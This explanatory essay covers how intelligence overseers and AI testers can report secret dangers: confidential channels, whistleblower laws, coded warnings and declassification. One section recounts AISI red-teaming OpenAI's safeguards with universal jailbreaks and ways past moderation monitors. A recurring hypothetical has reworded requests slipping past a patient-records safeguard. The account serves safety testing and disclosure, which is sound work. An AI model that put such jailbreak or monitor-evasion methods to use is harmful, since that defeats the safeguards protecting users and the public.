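The weakness of the 10-day clause is that the comment period can run past the model's release. If the analyst had needed three more days to confirm the result, the period would have ended the day after the release. A developer could also bring the release forward during the comment period. Before signing, she should ask for the period to end either ten days after it starts or three days before the planned release, whichever comes first, and to end immediately if the developer releases the model early.

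## Reporting the danger through confidential channels

The analyst's contract let her publish her conclusion. An overseer without that right can still tell people who are already entitled to hear the secret. This is the natural first step after finding a danger, because it breaks no secrecy rule, lets the overseer keep their access, and gives someone who may be able to remove the danger a chance to do so. But the public remains at risk while the overseer waits for an answer.

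### Whom to tell, and in what order

An intelligence overseer normally reports the danger to the agency first, because the agency holds the evidence and can correct an honest mistake fastest. If the agency refuses to act, the overseer can ask the committee to hold a closed hearing or use its subpoena and funding powers.

The next channel is an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside government and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies has a legal right of "direct access" to all the information the job requires. But according to the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office has no technical means of reaching most records held outside the intelligence director's own organisation. It often has to request them from units "closely associated with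 or even led by" the people it is investigating.

The FISA court can refuse or narrow a surveillance order. A senator has no regular way to bring a case there, but can press the Justice Department to correct a statement it has made to the judges. The president can end a programme, but overseers usually turn to him last because he may have approved it.

An AI tester starts with the developer, the only party that can change the model. Her director can raise the danger with the developer's senior executives, and so can the officials above the director, who include a minister in Britain and the commerce secretary in the United States. Any of them can ask the company to delay a release, but neither CAISI nor AISI can block one. Security agencies, such as the NSA or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, can sometimes warn likely victims to strengthen their defences without saying how they learned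 of the danger. Legislators can question ministers and change the law, but they are harder for a tester to reach, because British civil servants normally give evidence to Parliament on behalf of ministers and an American tester has to find a route that the Trade Secrets Act allows.

No law requires either order. An overseer should skip anyone the complaint is about, and should go straight to a higher recipient if the danger is too urgent to try each one in turn.

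### How the email-records programme ended

Private pressure seems to have worked against the NSA's bulk collection of email records, which ran alongside the phone programme. Wyden told the Senate in 2013 that he and Udall had spent much of 2011 asking intelligence officials for evidence that the email programme was useful. According to his speech in the Congressional Record, agencies had told Congress and the FISA court that it was effective, but could not support the claim when the senators pressed them. The email programme shut down in 2011.

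Wyden thought many of the officials had sincerely believed in a programme that was "close to worthless", and he did not accuse the officials of lying. He concluded that an overseer should always ask to see the evidence.

The senators had asked a factual question and were entitled to see the answer, so officials could not use secrecy as an excuse for withholding it. It also helped that officials could end the programme without a new law or a public admission of error.

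This is Wyden's own account, and it may overstate the senators' influence. The intelligence director's office later said the programme had ended for operational and resource reasons. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the NSA had found other legal ways to obtain much of the same information. If so, the senators helped to end a programme that the agency could do without, but the same private questions did not end the phone programme.

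### Senator Rockefeller's sealed letter

On 17 July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing with Vice President Dick Cheney about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. His staff told UPI (2005) that he had not heard of the programme before that day. After the meeting he wrote to Cheney by hand. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he raised "profound oversight issues" in the letter and expressed regret that the programme's secrecy prevented him from seeking advice.

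Rockefeller added that he was keeping a copy "in a sealed envelope" as a record, according to NBC News' *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*. The journalist James Risen, in a passage EFF reproduced, found no evidence that Cheney replied. The wiretapping continued without court approval. In December 2005, after the press had exposed the programme and President Bush had acknowledged it, Rockefeller retrieved the letter from the committee's secure offices and released it.

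The letter had little chance of changing anything. Cheney was one of the programme's strongest supporters and had no duty to answer. Rockefeller set no deadline for a reply and requested no particular action. He also couldn't ask his staff or an outside lawyer whether the programme was legal, so it was hard for him to turn his worry into a specific objection.

Rockefeller may have missed a better recipient for his letter. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended many of the same briefings. He said that Rockefeller could have raised his concerns with him or with the other legislators who knew about the programme. Roberts did not recall any objection, and remembered Rockefeller expressing "vocal support" as recently as two weeks before the letter became public. In an interview quoted in The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, Cheney later dismissed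 the letter as "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning one written to protect its author. Both men had reasons to play down the objection, but the letter proves only that Rockefeller had doubts on one day in 2003, not whether he repeated them.

### Flaws that developers fix, and releases they may not postpone

AI testers have had more success with private reports, at least for flaws that engineers can fix. OpenAI fixed the two ChatGPT Agent flaws described earlier within one business day of CAISI reporting them. CAISI had seen an early version of the product but found the flaws after its release, when customers were already using it.

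AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse is a better example of fixing problems before release. In May 2025 AISI began attacking the safeguards planned for ChatGPT Agent, released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor users' requests. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again.

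AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI closed gaps in its configuration that had let harmful material through without triggering moderation. It also improved its monitoring by testing it against universal jailbreaks AISI had found. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. This account comes from OpenAI, which wrote it to promote the partnership. It doesn't date each fix, but the schedule makes it very likely that some came before the releases.

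Private reporting suits this kind of fault because the developer and the tester both want it fixed. The tester can hand over a working attack, engineers can reproduce it, and both sides can check whether the repair works. This takes the developer a few days and makes the product safer.

Postponing a release is a much bigger sacrifice. The developer loses revenue, may fall behind rivals, and has to accept the tester's judgement about how much risk is too much. It can easily dispute that judgement. AISI itself considers the science too immature for a test to certify that a system is safe, and a developer can argue that a bad result is equally inconclusive.

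In the patient-records example, the developer might block the dangerous rewording in a day. If the tester then finds a second rewording, and then a third, she has evidence that the safeguard itself is unreliable and should ask for a delay. The developer can truthfully reply that it has fixed everything she reported. She would have a stronger case if both sides had agreed in advance how many successful attacks after a repair would be a reason to delay.

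### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that the law protects a person from being punished for, if they make it to a named recipient in a set way. For US intelligence agencies, the main procedure for reporting to Congress covers an "urgent concern", which means a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity. It must involve national security and be more than a disagreement about policy.

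The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether an urgent complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to Congress. If it does not, the complainant may still contact the intelligence committees directly, but must first get the director's instructions for doing so securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions.

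In 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. The employee alleged that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that a general counsel's office had failed to report a possible crime. Gabbard denied wrongdoing. The complainant's lawyers set out the chronology in Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026).

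The complainant sent a one-page summary in April 2025 and completed the filing on 21 May. On 4 June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not tell whether they were credible. On 6 June the complainant learned this and asked for instructions on contacting Congress. Johnson's office passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel.

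Three days later Johnson received new evidence and decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. She still could not assess the second. Her revised finding did not affect the complainant's right to approach Congress, but nobody told the complainant about it until February 2026. Meanwhile, the inspector general's office asked about the instructions at least once a month but did not receive them.

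In November the lawyers wrote to Gabbard themselves and copied both intelligence committees. She later said she first learned on 4 December that instructions were needed and took "immediate action" (Martina, 2026, *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*). The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that she had known about the complaint since June but believed the investigation was over.

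A new inspector general, Christopher Fox, hand-delivered the complaint on 2 February 2026, more than eight months after the complainant had finished filing it. He showed it only to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of both intelligence committees. They could not take notes and had to return it after reading. Fox said the intelligence report behind it was the most sensitive his office had ever handled in an urgent complaint. He also said he would probably not have judged the complaint urgent himself.

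The lawmakers who received the complaint split by party. *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reported that both Republican committee chairmen rejected the complaint, while Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, objected that his copy was heavily redacted. When the Gang of Eight asked for the underlying report, officials refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. Warner and his House counterpart, Jim Himes, called this unprecedented in a letter published in *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

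The complainant's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to brief lawmakers himself. Gabbard's general counsel warned Bakaj that he or his client could face criminal charges if they revealed classified material, according to the Associated Press's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). On 24 February, Warner and Himes wrote that the complainant still had no instructions.

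Warner argued that Gabbard had broken a 21-day limit, made up of 14 days for the inspector general and seven for the director. Gabbard replied that the limit applies only to complaints that are both urgent and apparently credible. She was probably right about the published procedure, but that is a flaw in the procedure, because it lets an official accused in a complaint delay it for months without missing a deadline. The complaint may well have been unfounded, as Fox and the chairmen suspected, but the procedure would delay a true one just as long.

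The procedure has sometimes had much greater effect. A 2019 complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine reached Congress and led to his first impeachment. The inspector general at the time had found the complaint credible. In 2026, ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* attacked that decision as based on second-hand evidence. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven urgent-concern complaints and sent none to Congress. It judged three not urgent and two ineligible, one complainant withdrew, and one case remained open.

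### Whom the whistleblower laws cover

Most AI testers cannot use the urgent-concern procedure. It is open only to current and former employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies, and one of the two ineligible complaints failed because the complainant worked for a defence contractor outside that group. An NSA employee who helps run the new classified benchmarks could use the procedure, but a CAISI employee at the Commerce Department could not. The complaint must also concern an intelligence activity, so a complaint about a company's dangerous model would not qualify.

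The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies, including those at CAISI. It protects reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee can take secret information to her department's inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers. The Act also protects some disclosures to Congress, but not of material that an intelligence agency has classified, so the NSA could close that route by classifying a test result. Because the Act is aimed at government wrongdoing, a complaint that officials had suppressed a finding would fit it better than a complaint about the developer alone.

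California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a developer's employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law does not cover government testers, outside evaluators or the developer's other employees. Those other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

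A federal bill would extend protection nationwide. Six senators from both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate committee responsible for labour. Under the bill, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a worker punished for reporting an AI security flaw to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager could get their job back with double back pay. LegisLetter recorded no further action by June 2026, and Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not include the bill in its August list of enacted laws.

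The bill's sponsor describes it as protecting people who develop and deploy AI. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, says that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs now discourage these people from approaching the government. The bill is not aimed mainly at government testers, and its remedies suit an employee better than an outside firm, which is usually punished by losing its next contract.

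Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including most civil servants, who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or dangers to health and safety. It therefore covers an AISI employee who reports a dangerous model to her managers. It does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as one that breaches the Official Secrets Act. The Act also protects a private evaluator's employees against their own employer, but it does not oblige a developer to keep working with the evaluator.

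The European Union's whistleblower directive is the most useful to outside evaluators. It covers contractors and self-employed people as well as employees, and it also protects companies connected with the person who reports. Recipients must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally respond within three months. Since August 2026 the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. But a model can be dangerous without breaching EU law, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in force.

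| Law | Government tester | Outside evaluator | Developer's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "urgent concern" procedure | Only at an intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Only as a contractor to an intelligence agency | No |
| US Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes, at CAISI | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, if responsible for safety risks |
| Federal AI whistleblower bill (not yet law) | Not its main concern | Doubtful | Yes |
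| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Yes, unless the disclosure is a crime | Its employees, against their own employer | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes, in member states, subject to secrecy rules | Yes | Yes |

Senators do not need these laws, because they are among the people a whistleblower is trying to reach.

### When to stop waiting

Silence is the most easily recognised sign of failure. If an official reassures the overseer only in conversation, the overseer should send the official a written summary and ask for corrections. If the official will not confirm or correct it, no one can rely on the answer later.

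Where the law sets no deadline, the overseer should set one, because a month's wait for a reply amounts to a refusal when a model is due out in two weeks. Rockefeller set no deadline in his letter. Gabbard's critics eventually named a date by which they would approach Congress. A tester might tell the developer that she will take the matter to her director in three days unless it agrees to fix the problem or delay the release.

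The overseer also needs to know who controls each step. The complaint about Gabbard went first to an inspector general, but it could not go further without instructions from her office. In May 2025 she had placed an adviser who still reported to her in the inspector general's office, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted by Whistleblower Aid. Her spokeswoman said he had found political bias there. Whatever his purpose, a complainant could reasonably doubt that the office was independent.

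Writing to a second authorised recipient can help. The inspector general's monthly reminders produced nothing for five months, but Gabbard says she learned of the problem less than two weeks after the lawyers wrote to her and copied Congress. The timing doesn't prove the letter was the cause, but an official who knows someone else is waiting for an answer has less to gain by ignoring the request.

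### What to write down

The overseer should keep a dated record of the finding, the evidence for it, and who heard about it. The record should also state what the overseer asked for, the deadline, and what the recipient did. An AI tester should add the exact version of the model, its settings, the number of attempts and successes, and the result of any retest after a repair. Without those details, a developer can later claim that the fault affected only an early version.

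Overseers need a separate record of each later conversation. Rockefeller's letter recorded his doubts in July 2003, but it could not settle the matter when Roberts claimed two years later that Rockefeller had supported the programme at many briefings. A short note after each briefing might have settled it.

The record must stay where the secrecy rules allow, since taking it home could be a crime. Someone other than the overseer should be able to confirm when it was written. Rockefeller kept his copy in the committee's secure offices, but Cheney later claimed that the senator could not find it and had asked the vice president's office for a copy. A dated receipt from the committee's security staff would have prevented that dispute.

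It also helps to write a version of the complaint with as few secrets as possible. The lawyers in the Gabbard case say their client deliberately left the most restricted material off the first page and added it only when investigators asked. Gabbard's office blamed the client for putting highly classified intelligence in the complaint form, and cited its sensitivity to explain the delay. An overseer who keeps the finding and the sensitive evidence in separate documents can show the finding to more people, and has proof of who asked for the rest.

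## Warning in public without stating the secret

An overseer who gets no answer through confidential channels can still issue a coded warning, which tells the public that something is wrong without revealing what it is. Wyden has issued so many that observers call them "the Wyden siren", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026). His record is long enough to examine whether people should believe these warnings, and whether an AI tester could expect the same trust.

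### Four ways to hint

Wyden's usual method is to name the law but not describe what the government does under it. People can then object to secret law without knowing what it allows. In 2011 the reporter Spencer Ackerman interviewed him on the understanding that he would say almost nothing. In Forever Wars' *Ron Wyden Only Talks Like This*, Ackerman recalls that Wyden described a "gap between what the public thinks the law says" and what the government secretly thought it said. Wyden could lawfully reveal that the gap existed, but not what the government was doing because of it. When Ackerman asked about Section 215, Wyden said only that he was "extremely interested in reforming" it.

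He did the same in March 2026 with a 2024 change to Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. In *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance*, Wyden (2026) explained that the new text could force anyone with access to communications, even a person repairing a cable box, to collect them for the government. He could discuss the text and the Biden administration's promise to use the power only in certain narrow circumstances, but those circumstances were secret.

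A senator can also ask an official a question in open session while already knowing the answer, as Wyden did with Clapper in 2013. Asking discloses nothing by itself, because senators often ask about things that are not happening. In January 2014, Wyden asked at a hearing about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A timeline from his office lists a letter that March in which the CIA's director acknowledged that the Act applied to the agency. According to the timeline, Wyden issued a statement six days later on the CIA's search of computers used by the Senate Intelligence Committee, which made the reason for his question clear.

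An overseer can also announce that a classified letter exists. On 4 February 2026, Senator Ron Wyden sent one to CIA Director John Ratcliffe and published a note saying that it expressed "deep concerns about CIA activities". The note, *Wyden Expresses “Deep Concerns about CIA Activities” in Classified Letter* (Ron Wyden's office, 2026), gave no further detail. Wyden told HuffPost that it was "all that I'm allowed to say publicly" (Common Dreams, 2026). The note identifies the agency and shows that a senator objected on a particular day. With Rockefeller's sealed letter of 2003, the public learned neither fact until two years later.

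Overseers can hint at a secret most precisely by disputing an official statement without giving the correct answer. In June 2013 Wyden and Udall told the NSA that a public fact sheet on its surveillance contained an inaccurate statement, which they identified only in a classified attachment. The NSA took the fact sheet off its website. In 2017 Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, gave a misleading answer about Section 702, and Wyden replied, "That was not my question." A reader could compare the question with the answer and see what Coats had avoided.

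Overseers can also draw attention to the limits of an official's exact wording. In 2013 Clapper wrote that "under this program" the NSA was not currently receiving data on the location of mobile phones, a denial that covered only one programme at one time. Wyden and Udall answered that the agency still claimed the authority to collect the data, according to Common Dreams' *When Wyden and Udall Talk NSA, Pay Close Attention*.

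### Is Wyden's record "essentially perfect"?

After the CIA letter, Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren* called Wyden's record "essentially perfect" and claimed he had been proved right every time. His 2011 warnings were correct. The table covers nine later cases, including some in which he named the subject openly.

| Warning | Date | What later emerged | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about whether the computer-hacking law binds the CIA | January 2014 | The CIA had searched computers used by the committee overseeing it | Whether a court would have found the search criminal |
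| Searches of Section 702 data for Americans' communications | January 2014 | Clapper confirmed in writing that agencies had made such searches | How many Americans' communications the agencies hold |
| Secret Justice Department opinion on commercial service agreements | 2015 | The department defended withholding a 2003 memo, probably the same opinion | How the opinion interprets the agreements |
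| Coats's answer on Section 702 | June 2017 | Techdirt cites no later disclosure | What a direct answer would have revealed |
| CIA bulk collection | Letter of April 2021, public in February 2022 | A declassified letter confirmed the programme | What kind of data the CIA collected |
| Government demands for push-notification records | December 2023 | Apple confirmed that the US government had barred it from discussing them | How often governments made the demands |
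| Unreleased 2022 report on telecoms security | Nomination blocked in April 2025 | The cybersecurity agency CISA said it intended to release the report | The report's findings |
| Classified letter about CIA activities | February 2026 | The committee's vice chairman said he shared many of the concerns | Which activities, and whether they were wrong |
| Secret interpretation of Section 702 | March 2026 | The government refused to declassify it | What it permits |

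Later disclosures confirmed three of these warnings and part of a fourth. None is known to have been a false alarm, but the public has not seen enough to judge the other five.

The CIA case shows how hard it can be to assess even a partly declassified warning. In April 2021 Senator Ron Wyden and his committee colleague Martin Heinrich wrote a classified letter asking the government to publish a report on the programme. Wyden's office released the letter the following year with *Newly Declassified Documents Reveal Previously Secret CIA Bulk Collection*. In *Senators Reveal CIA Bulk Collection Spy Program Operated Without Statutory Controls* (2022), the privacy group EPIC noted the senators' claim that the programme ran entirely outside the laws Congress had passed to govern such collection, but it could not say what information the CIA collected.

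The CIA replied that its records concerned foreign governments and foreign nationals, and that it might acquire information about Americans only incidentally. The Western Journal's *Shock Reports Allege CIA 'Exploiting Loopholes' to Cast Secret Dragnet* took this statement from an AP report. The CIA's statement is compatible with the senators' account, since a programme can target foreigners and still gather a great deal about Americans. Four years later, in an article that called Wyden's record "unblemished", Ackerman wrote that the public still didn't know what the CIA had collected.

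Some of Techdirt's other examples show that Wyden investigates well, but they are weak evidence about coded warnings because he stated the facts openly. After his office received a tip, he revealed that governments were demanding records of push notifications, the alerts that apps send to phones. He also exposed an immigration agency's bulk collection of Americans' financial records, which ended soon after his office asked about it.

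Any count of how often such warnings prove right is also biased, because a scandal can confirm a warning but little can disprove one while the material remains secret. Leakers and journalists also have more reason to expose serious abuses than harmless programmes, so the cases that become public are probably the ones that support the overseer who gave the warning.

Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, can see much of the same evidence as Wyden. On 30 April 2026 he accused Wyden on the Senate floor of a "long-standing practice of distorting highly classified material in public", The Intercept reported. Cotton gave no example, and supporters of the surveillance programme had reason to resent Wyden's warnings. But a truthful rebuttal might also have required secret evidence, so the public could not tell who was right.

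### Why people believe a warning they cannot check

Many listeners judge such a warning by the speaker's record. In *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted Wyden's March 2026 warning about Section 702 and added one sentence: "Over the decades, we have learned to take Wyden's warnings seriously." He offered no independent evidence about the new secret. Wyden's record is more persuasive because he has warned under presidents of both parties, so hostility to one administration cannot explain it.

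Wyden would also lose influence if he repeatedly exaggerated to his committee colleagues, who can read the same documents, even if voters never found out. In the April exchange Cotton told the Senate, "One of these days there are going to be some consequences". Wyden could lose his committee seat and the valuable access that comes with it, so his warnings deserve more belief than they would if he risked nothing by making them.

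Support from another person with access is even stronger evidence. After the February letter, a spokesperson for Mark Warner, the committee's vice chairman, said that Warner shared many of Wyden's concerns and had raised them with Ratcliffe. Wyden is therefore unlikely to have invented the problem or misread a single document. However, the two senators' judgements are not necessarily independent, because they sit on the same committee and may have discussed the evidence.

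A simple calculation shows how much the rate of false alarms matters. The figures are illustrative and do not estimate Wyden's actual record. Suppose that 5% of six-month periods hide a serious abuse. The senator warns in 80% of those periods and in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain an abuse and he warns in 40 of them. He also warns in 47.5 of the 950 periods without one, on average. The chance that a warning points to a serious abuse is therefore:

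40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

The warning raises the probability of serious abuse from 5% to about 46%. That would justify an investigation, though serious abuse would still be slightly less likely than not. The probability would rise to about 81% if the senator warned in only 1% of harmless periods, but to only about 17% if he warned in 20% of them. A senator who hints often must therefore be right about small matters as well as large ones, or listeners will learn little from his next hint.

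If a second senator with the same error rates reached the same conclusion independently and also warned the public, the probability would rise from 46% to about 93%. If she had only trusted her colleague, it would stay at 46%. Warner's support falls somewhere between these cases.

### What an AI tester could say

Like Wyden, an AI tester could discuss public rules. If a developer's safety policy did not require it to retest a model after repairing its safeguards, she could criticise that omission without mentioning any model she had examined. A government employee would usually need permission to speak publicly, and the criticism would be riskier if she had never commented on such policies before. Private evaluators have more freedom when they publish general advice before taking on a client.

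The question method is harder for a tester to use because she has no public hearing at which a developer must appear. She could help a legislator prepare questions if the law allowed her to share the information. She also lacks Wyden's long public record. If her first warning remained secret for years, outsiders could not tell whether to trust a second one.

Evaluators can more easily disclose that a developer reviewed or cut their report, as METR has done. This gives readers a reason to be careful, but they also need to know whether such changes or reviews are routine. If a developer's lawyers review every report, readers can't infer anything about one report's findings from the fact that it was reviewed. A note that the developer removed evidence supporting a main conclusion would be more informative, provided the evaluator had the right to publish it.

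Refusing to endorse a release likewise works as a warning only if the overseer usually gives endorsements. Suppose a private evaluator usually states that it found no reason to delay a model, then declines to say so about the next one. Customers would have grounds to ask the developer why. AISI couldn't warn anyone this way, because it never endorses releases.

### When a missing report means danger

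Readers can learn something from a tester's silence only if the tester would probably have spoken had the result been harmless. Suppose that 10 of every 100 tests find a serious danger, but the tester can publish only two of those 10 results, perhaps because developers object to the other eight.

If the tester publishes 90% of its harmless results, nine harmless reports are also missing. Eight of the 17 missing reports then describe a danger, so for a reader who knows that a test took place but finds no report, the probability of danger rises from 10% to about 47%. If the tester publishes only 30% of its harmless results, 71 reports are missing, and the same eight dangerous ones make up only 11% of them.

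| Harmless results published | Dangerous results published | Missing reports per 100 tests | Chance that a missing report hides a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 17 (8 dangerous, 9 harmless) | About 47% |
| 30% | 20% | 71 (8 dangerous, 63 harmless) | About 11% |
| None | None | 100 (10 dangerous, 90 harmless) | 10% |

In the last case, readers can learn nothing from silence. CAISI is close to that position because it publishes few of its evaluations. The reported halt of June 2026 would have made each missing report even less informative, since a general ban would explain them all. AISI publishes more about named models, so a missing AISI report might mean more, but outsiders don't know what share of its harmless results it publishes.

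The reader must also know that a test happened and when its report was due. A customer cannot notice a missing report from a test nobody announced, and the White House framework allows unannounced tests. Even after an announced test, the report may be late because staff are busy or the developer wants to check a technical detail.

An evaluator could make its silence more informative by publishing a register of its tests with a reporting deadline for each. It would also need to commit to publishing every harmless result that is safe to release. Developers with good results might welcome this commitment because it would distinguish them from developers with something to hide. A developer that expected a bad result would have reason to refuse the register, so the evaluator would need to agree on the register and its other publication terms with the developer before it gets access.

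### Notices that disappear

A "warrant canary" is a statement that an internet company publishes regularly to say it has received no secret order for customer data. If the company receives such an order, it stops publishing the statement so that readers can infer what happened. The name comes from the canaries that miners once took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

Apple said in its first report on government data requests, in 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215. Later reports left out the sentence, and journalists noticed in 2014. Readers could not tell from the omission alone whether Apple had received an order or had dropped the sentence because of new government rules on how companies could describe secret requests.

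The legality of canaries is also uncertain, and no US court is known to have settled it. Supporters argue that a government may order a company to keep quiet but usually cannot force it to publish a lie. A court might instead decide that deliberately removing a notice reveals the order just as a direct statement would. Australia's 2015 data-retention law restricts canaries in one area by forbidding people to disclose that a warrant for journalists' communications data does or does not exist.

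An AI evaluator's dispute would often be about a contract. An NDA may forbid both direct and indirect disclosure of results, and a judge could treat withdrawing a notice as indirect disclosure. The argument that the government cannot force someone to lie would be little help against a developer enforcing a promise the evaluator made freely. A contract that expressly permits the evaluator to post and remove the notice would be safer than a signal the developer never agreed to.

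The notice also has to say that something rare has not happened. AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so it would long ago have had to withdraw a statement that no model had failed. A better notice might say: "In the past six months, no developer has released a model after we advised it to wait." If the notice disappeared, customers would learn that a developer had released a model against the evaluator's advice. If the evaluator had tested only one new model in that time, they would also learn which developer.

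### Vague alarms, wrong guesses and broken contracts

People outside government can do little with a warning about unspecified "CIA activities". The Independent's *Senator expresses ‘deep concern’ about CIA activity in cryptic letter* reported that it was unclear whether Wyden meant activities at home or abroad, and that the CIA did not immediately respond to the newspaper. The article also described the CIA's plans in Venezuela and the complaint against Gabbard. Readers might have connected these to the letter without any evidence that Wyden meant either. Ackerman refused to list possible subjects for that reason.

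Other legislators can do more with a coded warning, because it can lead them to evidence they are allowed to read. Wyden (2026), in *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance*, told the Senate that the Director of National Intelligence had refused to declassify the secret interpretation of Section 702. Wyden had left a classified explanation in a secure room for senators, and his public speech gave them a reason to read it before they voted. Voters could ask whether their senator had gone to read it, though they could not learn what it said.

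Supporters can make a warning sound stronger than it was. In March 2026 Wyden said that Americans would be stunned that the government had taken so long to declassify the matter and that Congress had debated the law with too little information. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* reported that people would be stunned by what the NSA was doing, and inferred that the secret "almost certainly" meant mass surveillance. Wyden hadn't said that, though it may be true. If the secret turns out to be narrower, people may blame him for a claim that others added.

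Listeners can also confuse separate secrets. On 10 March 2026, Wyden described a matter he had asked successive administrations to declassify "for years". He later called for the release of a FISA court ruling dated 17 March, which was still secret in late October according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling*. The ruling cannot be the matter he described on 10 March, because the court signed it a week later.

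A hint specific enough to help customers can also help attackers. If a tester says that hospitals should avoid a particular new model, attackers may start looking for weaknesses in how it handles patient records. Several statements that seem harmless separately can help them too when combined. Before adding a detail, the tester has to consider what her earlier statements and public documents already reveal.

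The analyst who found the patient-records weakness also has to read her contract, since some NDAs cover the existence of the engagement as well as its results. Suppose she has given the developer a veto over publication, and she posts on social media that hospitals should "think carefully" about new AI models this month. Most hospital managers would not know which model she meant, but anyone who knew whom she was working for could guess, and the developer could use the post as evidence that she had broken the agreement.

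The analyst would have been safer publishing a list of questions for hospitals before she accepted the contract. For example, hospitals could ask every supplier whether independent testers had tried rewording dangerous requests and whether the developer had fixed every failure before release. She could then keep recommending the list without hinting at what she had found.

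## Seeking official release of the finding

An overseer whose hints are too vague to help anyone can ask for the secret itself to be released. In the United States, the agency that classified the information can declassify it, as can officials with authority over that agency, up to the president. Overseers normally can't declassify it themselves, even when many people are in danger.

The overseer can still press for release in ways ranging from a private request to a lawsuit. In 2026, Wyden and his allies tried several of these to get a FISA court ruling dated 17 March released.

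### One cleared sentence

The smallest request an overseer can make is for permission to say one sentence. The overseer writes the exact words and asks the agency to confirm that they are unclassified, or to declassify them. Officials then have to judge the harm of releasing one sentence instead of a whole document.

Wyden did this in 2012, while he was blocking a bill to renew Section 702. On 20 July the office of the Director of National Intelligence told him he could say that the FISA court had, at least once, found some collection under Section 702 unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. It also let him say that the government had sometimes circumvented the spirit of the law. The office claimed that the government had since fixed the problems.

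In that sentence, the government confirmed that a court had ruled against it, so people no longer had to take Wyden's word that something was wrong. The sentence did not describe what the NSA had collected, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation now knew what to request, and it sued for the ruling that August. A year later the government released the ruling, which Judge John Bates had signed in October 2011. It showed that the NSA had been collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year.

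Snowden's leaks, which began two months before the release, probably did more than the lawsuit to bring it about. The release also came too late for the vote Wyden had wanted to influence, because Congress had renewed Section 702 in December 2012.

A government tester with a clearance can make a similar request formally. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets people with authorised access challenge a marking they believe is wrong. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, and the order also forbids them to retaliate against a challenger. The agency is supposed to answer within 60 days. If it has not answered after 120 days, the challenger can go to an interagency appeals panel.

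Such a challenge is most likely to succeed when the tester wants to release only a conclusion, such as "the safeguards failed", and keep the method secret. Even if the challenge succeeds, the Trade Secrets Act still protects the developer's information.

### The committee's power to publish

The Senate Intelligence Committee can publish classified information without the executive branch's agreement. Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400 sets out the steps.

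| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request a vote on publishing the information | Any member of the committee | The committee must meet to vote within five days |
| Decide whether publication would serve the public interest | The committee, by majority vote | None |
| If the executive branch wants the information kept secret, consult the Senate's two party leaders and then notify the president | The committee | None |
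| Object in writing, certifying that the threat to the national interest outweighs the public interest | The president personally | Five days, after which the committee may publish if he has not objected |
| Refer a disputed case to the full Senate | The committee, by majority vote, or the two party leaders jointly | None |
| Debate the matter in closed session | The full Senate | From the fourth day of session after the committee reports the matter, to the ninth at the latest |
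| Vote in public on whether to publish, refuse or return the matter to the committee for a final decision | The full Senate | Immediately after the closed session |

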